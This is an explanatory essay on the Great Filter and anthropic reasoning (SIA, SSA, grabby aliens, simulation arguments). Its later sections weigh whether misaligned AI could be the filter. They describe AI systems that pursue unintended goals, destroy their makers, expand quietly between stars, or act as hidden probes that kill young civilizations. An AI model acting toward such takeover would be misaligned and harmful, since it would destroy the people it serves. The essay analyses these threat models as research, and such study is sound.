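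One objection is that we already know we are on Earth, so civilizations elsewhere could not be us and shouldn't count. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* makes this objection and then withdraws it. Suppose there are four planets, and an early filter would leave life on one of them while a late filter would leave it on all four. The chance that anyone exists on Earth is then one in four if the filter is early and 100% if it is late. Our existence therefore favors the late filter by four to one, even though we could only have been on Earth.

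SSA can also point to a late filter. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, a thesis that followed the original post, Grace (2010) compared SIA, SSA and a third principle, which weights each world by the chance that it contains anyone with exactly your experiences. SIA and the third principle reliably raised the expected risk of extinction. With SSA, the result depended on the reference class. If the class includes later people who have survived the dangers ahead, a large future filter leaves fewer of them and makes our position more typical, as in the Doomsday Argument. If it also includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favors smaller filters between those stages and ours. SSA makes no such adjustment for filters outside the reference class. Grace concluded that we should expect a higher risk of extinction if we are confident that one of the three principles is correct.

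### Slow expansion as a late filter

A late filter need not kill anyone. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, separated the share of civilizations that expand, q, from the speed at which they do so, v, as a fraction of light speed. In their model, the number of civilizations that find themselves where we are, at our stage and in unoccupied space, is proportional to

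γ e^(−γqv³s)

Here γ is the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear, and the constant s reflects how much room and time earlier civilizations had to reach us. The exponential is the share of space still empty. Olson and Ord give equal prior weight to each power of ten for γ, over a wide range. Summing over all possible rates then gives each combination of q and v a weight proportional to 1/(qv³).

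If you initially consider top travel speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light equally likely, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes you 99.9 percent confident in the slower one. The faster civilizations would fill 729 times as much space in the same time, leaving far less room for civilizations like ours to arise. Part of the late filter may therefore be that space travel is slow or infeasible.

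But Olson and Ord show that not all of the shift can be this harmless. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving long enough to build starships and then choosing to use them, SIA lowers the estimate of each. Someone who thought it equally likely that 90 percent or 9 percent of civilizations survive would become 91 percent confident in the lower figure. This applies only to dangers that every civilization faces and that prevent expansion, so whether it applies to misaligned AI depends partly on whether such an AI would itself expand.

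The share of civilizations that expand can be smaller without reducing the total number of expansions. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) found that SIA favors expanding civilizations being as common as the emptiness of our region allows. The expected number whose territory we could see is 1/v³ − 1, where v is their speed as a fraction of light speed, or about a thousand if they travel at a tenth of light speed. Astronomers could therefore test the prediction of slow travel. If a survey able to detect every such territory found none, it would cancel the shift toward low speeds. If it could detect only a tenth of them, an empty result would reduce confidence in the slower speed from 99.9 to 88 percent. Neither result would change the estimate of q. Only humanity's own successful expansion would reverse the shift in q.

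### Objections to the argument

Stuart Armstrong, who at first accepted Grace's argument, later objected that it leaves out time. A civilization that arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, since few others could have arisen before it. Under SIA, we should expect many civilizations at our stage now. To infer a late filter, we also have to assume that there were many earlier civilizations that failed to expand. Perhaps life everywhere took billions of years to get started and is only now reaching our stage. Such a universe would be full of civilizations but need no filter, and it too would be more probable under SIA.

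Armstrong also showed that the result depends on the prior probabilities. For example, four worlds could be equally likely, two with an early filter and two with a late one, with one world in each pair having twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA would then raise the probability of the more crowded world in each pair but leave the odds between early and late unchanged. With other priors, SIA raised the probability of an early filter from 10 to 12 percent.

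Grace replied that for worlds of any given size, SIA still makes a late filter more likely. Armstrong's example obscures this because he made the worlds with early filters large enough to compensate, and the same method could cancel almost any evidence. Grace also answered that if we can work out where the filter was in the past, it probably hasn't moved recently. Armstrong accepted that SIA probably increases the chance of a late filter, but expected the effect to be small.

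Olson and Ord partly answer the objection about timing, because their calculation tracks when civilizations appear and how far they have spread, and they still find a large shift. But they assume that civilizations appear at a rate that roughly follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay for evolution. A universe in which nearly all civilizations reached our stage at the same moment would not fit that assumption.

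Other critics reject SIA itself. In Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. When they plan an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd, and Grace uses the same kind of reasoning to reach conclusions about space travel and survival. But SSA also allows surprising conclusions by reasoning alone, as the Doomsday Argument shows. Olson and Ord suggest judging SIA partly by its predictions. If SIA is right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send small probes to nearby stars at a fifth of light speed, should run into unexpected difficulties. If much faster travel starts to look practical, both the low-speed prediction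 and the extra risk to humanity become less credible.

SIA also has a problem if the universe is infinite, because there would then be infinitely many civilizations at our stage whether they were common or rare, and the totals would give no reason to favor either possibility. Olson and Ord avoid this by counting observers per unit of volume, which restores the argument but requires an assumption beyond SIA. Applying SSA in an infinite universe removes Grace's argument but brings back the ordinary Doomsday Argument.

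### Simulated observers

Xu, whose essay draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that Grace left out most of the observers who could be us. A civilization that spread across galaxies could run computer simulations of people in our apparent situation. Xu supposes that such a civilization would produce a trillion times as many of these people per galaxy as there would be if civilizations were common but never expanded. SIA would then favor expansion with simulations by a trillion to one, and only enormous doubts about whether such simulations are feasible or conscious could outweigh that. SIA would therefore imply that we are probably living in a simulation run by an expanding civilization, and would give no strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation.

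If we are in a simulation, our civilization will probably still not fill a galaxy. Simulating an early civilization takes much less computation than simulating one that fills a galaxy, so most simulations would probably end before their inhabitants got that far. If we assume we are not simulated, Grace's argument applies unchanged. That case matters for decisions because our choices may have far larger consequences outside a simulation. Xu does not endorse SIA, and his main point is that anyone who uses it to reason about the filter should also accept its other strange results.

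### Why humanity seems early

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start instead from when we appeared. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times longer. If reaching our stage takes several hard steps, a planet's chance of getting there rises steeply with the time it stays habitable. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilizations should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues find that more than 99 percent should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

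"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" argues that expanding civilizations, which it calls "grabby", will soon fill the universe and that no civilization like ours can arise in a region they have already taken. This would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history, since civilizations like ours must arise before grabby ones reach their region.

The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They set the rate at which expanding civilizations appear by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one. They infer the speed of expansion from the absence of visible alien territory. If these civilizations spread at 90 percent of light speed, then 73 percent of those that began where we could now see them would already have reached us. If one had, we could not have arisen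 here, so observers like us would usually see an empty sky. Slow expansion would leave large territories visible, and we see none, so the model strongly disfavors speeds below about a third of light speed, which is the opposite of Olson and Ord's SIA result.

On these estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. We or our descendants might meet one 200 million to two billion years from now, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. With the paper's average of 100 million stars per galaxy, that is one expanding civilization per 10^13 to 3 × 10^15 stars. The filter would still be very large, but much smaller than Hanson's earlier figure of one in 10^22.

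How much of this filter lies ahead depends on the ratio of "quiet" civilizations to expanding ones, which the model doesn't determine. The ratio would have to exceed 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed ten million to one for us to expect one active there now, assuming that each lasts a million years. Our own chance of expanding would be less than one in 10,000 in the first case and less than one in ten million in the second, so hopes of finding neighbors conflict with hopes for our own future. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favors the higher ratios.

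The inference about speed also assumes that we would recognize occupied space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand while leaving only weak signs, in which case seeing no frontier would be poor evidence that there is none. Hanson and colleagues allow that occupied and unoccupied regions may differ only subtly. The empty sky would then no longer constrain estimates of expansion speed, and astronomers could look for faint circular borders between the regions.

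In 2022 Tristan Cook questioned whether our early appearance needs explaining. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with observers on planets that stay habitable about as long as Earth, but they find us early by comparing us with all advanced life. Cook argues that we are not especially early within the first group. If we use the second group for both purposes, our early appearance is evidence that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are rarely suitable for life. Using either group consistently weakens the case for a deadline.

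### What SIA and SSA imply in the same model

Cook built a model that included hard steps, planet lifetimes and expanding civilizations, and applied both rules to it. In the best-fitting world, about 2.5 percent of civilizations at our stage go on to expand, which is still roughly 7,000 expansions in a volume the size of the observable universe. SIA gives most of its probability to worlds like this.

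SSA puts more weight on worlds in which we are alone. With civilizations at our stage as the reference class, it gives about 85 percent confidence that no other expanding civilization will arise in our future light cone, the part of the universe we could still affect. This result depends on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If we were certain that they can, we would again need to explain why we appeared so early, and SSA would favor other expanding civilizations instead.

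The 2.5 percent is a poor measure of the risk ahead because Cook's prior ruled out any chance of expansion below one percent. The model could not have produced a chance as low as one in a million, however strongly SIA favored a late filter. When Cook added simulated observers, SIA no longer implied that civilizations usually fail to expand, as Xu had argued.

### From probabilities to decisions

In a 2019 analysis, Lukas Finnveden largely avoids choosing between SIA and SSA by asking how we should act. The analysis uses Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which having many people in your situation doesn't make a world more probable. But if they all reason as you do, you are in effect choosing for all of them, so your decision matters more in worlds that contain more of them. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare across the universe should then act just as a believer in SIA would.

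If the filter lies ahead, however, there are more copies of us, but each can achieve less. Suppose one world has a thousand times as many civilizations at our stage as another, but each is a thousandth as likely to expand. A choice made in the first world is repeated a thousand times as often, but each civilization can expect to influence only a thousandth as much of the future. The two effects roughly cancel, so we should plan using the odds of a late filter that we would have given before considering our own existence.

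Finnveden therefore set aside worlds in which expansion is nearly impossible and asked how crowded the remaining worlds would be. When each world is weighted by the number of copies of us it contains, the median chance that an Earth-like planet produces an expanding civilization was about 4 in 10^17. On average, probes from Earth would be the first to arrive in only about 5 percent of the space they could reach. Without us, other civilizations would eventually take about two thirds of that 5 percent. If they would use it as well as we would, preventing human extinction would be worth a little over a third as much as if their use of it had no value.

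The cancellation works only if most of what matters lies in the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, on every planet where the same choice arises, should still give extra weight to worlds with a late filter.

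## Could misaligned AI or another future danger be the filter?

Bostrom argues that a danger can be a late filter only if it could plausibly stop virtually every advanced civilization, not just probably stop ours. It must also stop them permanently. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilization that collapsed a thousand times and took a thousand years to recover each time would have lost only a million years. The danger must therefore be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys a planet's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential.

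Most dangers cannot be the filter because a few civilizations would survive them. *Don't fear the Filter* (Alexander, 2014) uses the example of global warming, which might destroy 100 million of every billion civilizations, or even 900 million. Some would still get into space before they ruined their planets, and we should see the results.

### How much of the silence a danger can explain

If the whole filter is about one in 10^22, as Hanson estimated, we can calculate how much of it a given danger would account for.

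| Share of civilizations stopped | Factor supplied | Powers of ten supplied, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| all but one in a million | 1 million | 6 |

The first row uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of being destroyed within a century, as cited in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026). That risk is alarming for us, but it would explain almost none of the silence, because if every civilization faced it once, five in six would survive. Even a danger that only one in a thousand civilizations survived would leave 19 of the 22 powers of ten unexplained.

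Several dangers together can stop more civilizations than one can, because the chances of surviving each one multiply. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single filter, and that civilizations may simply be unlikely to survive for long in a dangerous universe. For example, if civilizations faced a one percent risk of destruction every century, only one in 10^22 would last 500,000 years. But about 90 percent would last a thousand years, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a few decades might be enough to start expanding. Accumulated risk explains the silence only if expansion takes far longer than that.

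### Natural disasters, war and tyranny

Natural disasters are too rare and too local to be the future filter. According to Wilman and colleagues, an asteroid about 10 kilometers across hits Earth roughly every 100 million years, so only one civilization in 10,000 would suffer such an impact in its first 10,000 years. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant stars, can be lethal over thousands of light years, and *Fermi and Lotka* calls them possibly the closest thing we know of to a Great Filter. But Wilman and colleagues estimate that bursts and exploding stars together cause a catastrophe on Earth only about once in a billion years. These events could have interrupted the long evolution of life, but nearly every civilization would escape them in the short time it needed to start expanding.

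Nuclear war and engineered pandemics depend more on circumstances that probably differ between species. Some would be less quarrelsome than we are, or would settle other planets before their worst war. A pandemic would have to reach every isolated group, because a few thousand survivors might rebuild. Even Hanson's one-in-a-million chance of escaping war or ecological collapse would account for only six of the filter's 22 powers of ten.

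A permanent totalitarian regime, which Bostrom also lists, could end a civilization's prospects without killing anyone. New methods of surveillance and mind control might protect it from revolution. To be the filter, such regimes would have to arise almost everywhere and prevent expansion for billions of years. They would also have to choose not to expand themselves, even to keep rivals away.

Bostrom thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always destroys them. A physics experiment with unforeseen effects would fit. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so curious species might all try the same experiment and be wiped out without warning. Its effects would also have to be hard to see from a distance. If the experiment set off a slowly growing region of destroyed space, astronomers should have noticed the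 damage to stars. Nobody has identified such an experiment, and it fits mainly because we can imagine it with whatever properties a late filter needs.

### Falling population

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that low birth rates could be the filter, even without a disaster. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and it takes about 2.1 to keep a population steady. If the average settles at 1.35, Dougan calculates that the population will fall below 10,000 around the year 3000. At 0.6, that would happen in 2434.

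Dougan expects the same decline elsewhere. Any species that builds a civilization will have few predators, and it will probably develop medicine that keeps its young alive and contraception that lets it choose how many to have. As life becomes more comfortable, having children competes with more attractive alternatives.

The forecast applies one average birth rate over many centuries, although groups differ in how many children they have. A community of 10,000 people that grew by one percent a year would number about 200 million after a thousand years. The population would die out only if every such community, on every inhabited planet, adopted the majority's low birth rate. A slow decline would also leave centuries to launch probes.

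Machines could keep running after their makers were gone. Dougan replies that machines will probably never become conscious and will stop working once nobody needs them, and cites as evidence that no machines have colonized the galaxy. But a machine could copy itself without being conscious, and if civilizations are rare, the absence of alien machines is not evidence of what machines would do.

### The case for AI

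A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Bostrom included superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the possible existential catastrophes. It seems at first a better candidate for the filter than war or disease. Any technological species would find AI useful, and making a highly capable system pursue the right goals might be equally hard for all of them. Such a system might also find the survivors that a war or a pandemic would miss.

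As Wilman and colleagues summarize it, Garrett's *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilization will probably build superintelligent AI before it has settled other planets, when a single catastrophe can still destroy it. Garrett suggests that technological civilizations may therefore last only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, a lifespan that short would leave one or two civilizations in the galaxy sending radio signals now.

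Short-lived civilizations could explain why we hear no signals, but the silent sky also requires that nobody has expanded. If one or two civilizations exist at a time and each lasts 100 to 200 years, about one new civilization appears every century. Over five billion years, that is 50 million in our galaxy alone, each ending with a powerful AI. If one in a million of those AIs had spread between the stars, there would have been about 50 expansions.

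### Why an expanding AI cannot be the filter

Grace pointed out in 2010 that an AI which replaces its makers would probably expand too. Almost any large goal is easier with more energy and matter, and most of both lie beyond the home planet. Wilman and colleagues note that artificial beings are also better suited to long voyages than biological ones, which is one reason many researchers expect any aliens we find to be machines.

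An AI that spreads between the stars has passed the Great Filter, even if its makers are all dead, because a distant observer could still see an expansion from their planet. Misaligned AI could therefore destroy humanity without helping to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. If civilizations were common and such AIs usually replaced them, we should see what the AIs had built.

We might not see an AI that spread at close to the speed of light, for the same reason that we would rarely see any civilization expanding that fast. This weakens the evidence against fast-moving AIs, but they still wouldn't be a filter, because each would be a successful expansion. If they had started often enough, one would probably have taken over our region before we evolved.

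Wilman and colleagues say that finding the technology of superintelligent machines, especially far from any signs of life, could be evidence for a late filter like Garrett's, which acts on biological civilizations. Such a discovery would be bad news for people, but it would also show that some planets produce beings that last.

### Could AI destroy its makers and leave no trace?

An AI might destroy its makers and then fail because it couldn't maintain itself. For instance, it could help design a weapon without being able to run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. For this to happen almost everywhere, AI would nearly always have to become capable of killing everyone before it became self-sufficient. If it left survivors, they could rebuild and try again, perhaps with a more capable AI. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, suggests that even a self-sufficient AI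 might not last, because general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to its possessor, and an artificial version would then have the same problem. But Klotz is comparing how long species survive, and an AI's expansion could outlast the AI itself if it sent out probes a thousand years before destroying itself.

AI might also have limited goals. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilizations will hand strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would have no reason to do it. This would apply to well-behaved AI as much as to misaligned AI.

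Ivliev, in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that even an AI with modest goals could want a backup far from home. Sending one is worthwhile when

pV > c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the backup. For an advanced civilization the cost would be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of light speed needs about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or roughly nine hours of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer at Earth's distance from the Sun.

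An AI that cared only about finishing one task might place no value on surviving afterward, so Ivliev's condition would not influence it. But for limited goals to explain the filter, nearly every AI that any civilization built would have to be like this. If one in a thousand wanted to expand, limited goals would reduce the number of expanding AIs by a factor of only a thousand.

The remaining possibility is that AI expands unseen. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes simulations based on the Drake equation in which artificial intelligence occupied the Milky Way in most runs. It suggests that such machines would avoid producing detectable signs of their presence because doing so would waste resources. Ivliev also expects machines to spread quietly, as small probes that lie dormant for long periods and produce little heat. If all of them did so, the galaxy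 could be full of AI and the sky would look the same as it does now. But every AI would have to leave nearly all the starlight around it unused, even if more energy would help it achieve its goals.

Ivliev does not think quiet machines are common near us, because one old civilization able to build them could have seeded our region within about ten million years, and we have found no artifacts. Ivliev therefore places the filter before the stage at which machines can maintain and extend industry in space without constant help, a stage humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years. The absence of artifacts is weak evidence so far, because hardly anyone has looked and a small dormant probe on an asteroid would be easy to miss.

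Wilman and colleagues also discuss "deadly probes", self-copying machines that stay hidden and destroy young civilizations. Their existence would be consistent with everything we observe. However, whoever built the first ones must have got through the filter. Hanson also asked why such probes would not take over the systems they visited, since that would give them the material to make more.

### What the silence implies about the risk from AI

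Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that civilizations at our stage are common and a 70 percent chance that they are extremely rare, whatever happens to them later. Suppose also that we would notice an expansion if civilizations were common. The table adds invented probabilities for what happens to civilizations after our stage.

| What happens to civilizations at our stage | Invented prior | After seeing the silent sky | If we also learned that such civilizations are common |
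|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI often replaces them and expands | 40% | 37% | about 0% |
| They often expand under their own control | 40% | 37% | about 0% |
| Almost none of them leads to any expansion | 20% | 26% | about 100% |

Seeing no alien civilizations lowers the probability of the first row by only three percentage points, because their rarity already explains why we see none. It raises the probability that civilizations are rare by 22 points, from 70 to 92 percent. Someone who is confident that misaligned AI is common and expands through space should therefore conclude that the filter is early.

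The last column shows the reverse inference. If we learned that civilizations like ours were common, perhaps after finding fossils of complex life on Mars, we would have to expect something that ends or confines civilizations and leaves no successor. An expanding AI could not be that danger, so its share of the total risk would fall. Someone who expects a late filter because they use the self-indication assumption should make the same adjustment. But the total risk to humanity would be higher, and AI could still contribute to it in one of the ways that leave no trace.

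*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* dismisses the danger of AI that consumes resources without limit because we see no sign of alien activity in the sky. Unless humanity is unique, the essay argues, something must stop such growth before it becomes visible to us. The essay still treats the Great Filter as a serious worry. Its conclusion about AI depends on humanity not being unique, but an early filter would make us nearly unique. We would then see no alien activity however dangerous AI was.

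The case that AI is dangerous rests on evidence about how developers train AI systems, what goals the systems acquire, and whether people can correct them once they are very capable. We can learn almost nothing about this by looking at distant stars. Wilman and colleagues warn that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence within a few centuries, but find its implications for the Great Filter "less clear-cut".

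### What a late filter would mean for our priorities

If we became confident that the filter was late, we would have reason to worry more about dangers that every civilization meets and that leave nothing behind to expand, such as unknown technologies and permanent tyranny, and relatively less about asteroids. This would only adjust estimates that are based on direct evidence, since a danger that could never be the filter might still kill us.

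Hanson suggested being especially cautious about physics experiments that might destroy the world, and protecting ecosystems even if that substantially slowed economic growth. He also proposed giving higher priority to refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, so that some people could survive a great disaster. A refuge could help after a war or a pandemic, but not if an experiment destroyed the planet.

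In *Future filter fatalism*, Shulman (2012) argues that our choosing precautions like these to escape a late filter is itself evidence that they will fail. Other civilizations in our position would probably have thought of them too, and almost none of those civilizations got through. Shulman introduces the problem with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

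Suppose that only one civilization in a million at our stage ever expands. If half of them build refuges, those that do can have at most a two in a million chance of expanding, since otherwise more than one in a million would expand overall. But a precaution that only one civilization in a million takes could work every time. So to expect a plan to save us, we would need good reason to think that very few civilizations at our stage adopt it. Knowing about the Great Filter would not make us unusual, because other civilizations can also see that there are no signs of life elsewhere.

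The problem is much less severe for a milder danger. If half of all civilizations build refuges and one civilization in ten expands, those with refuges could have a 20 percent chance of expanding, while those without have none.
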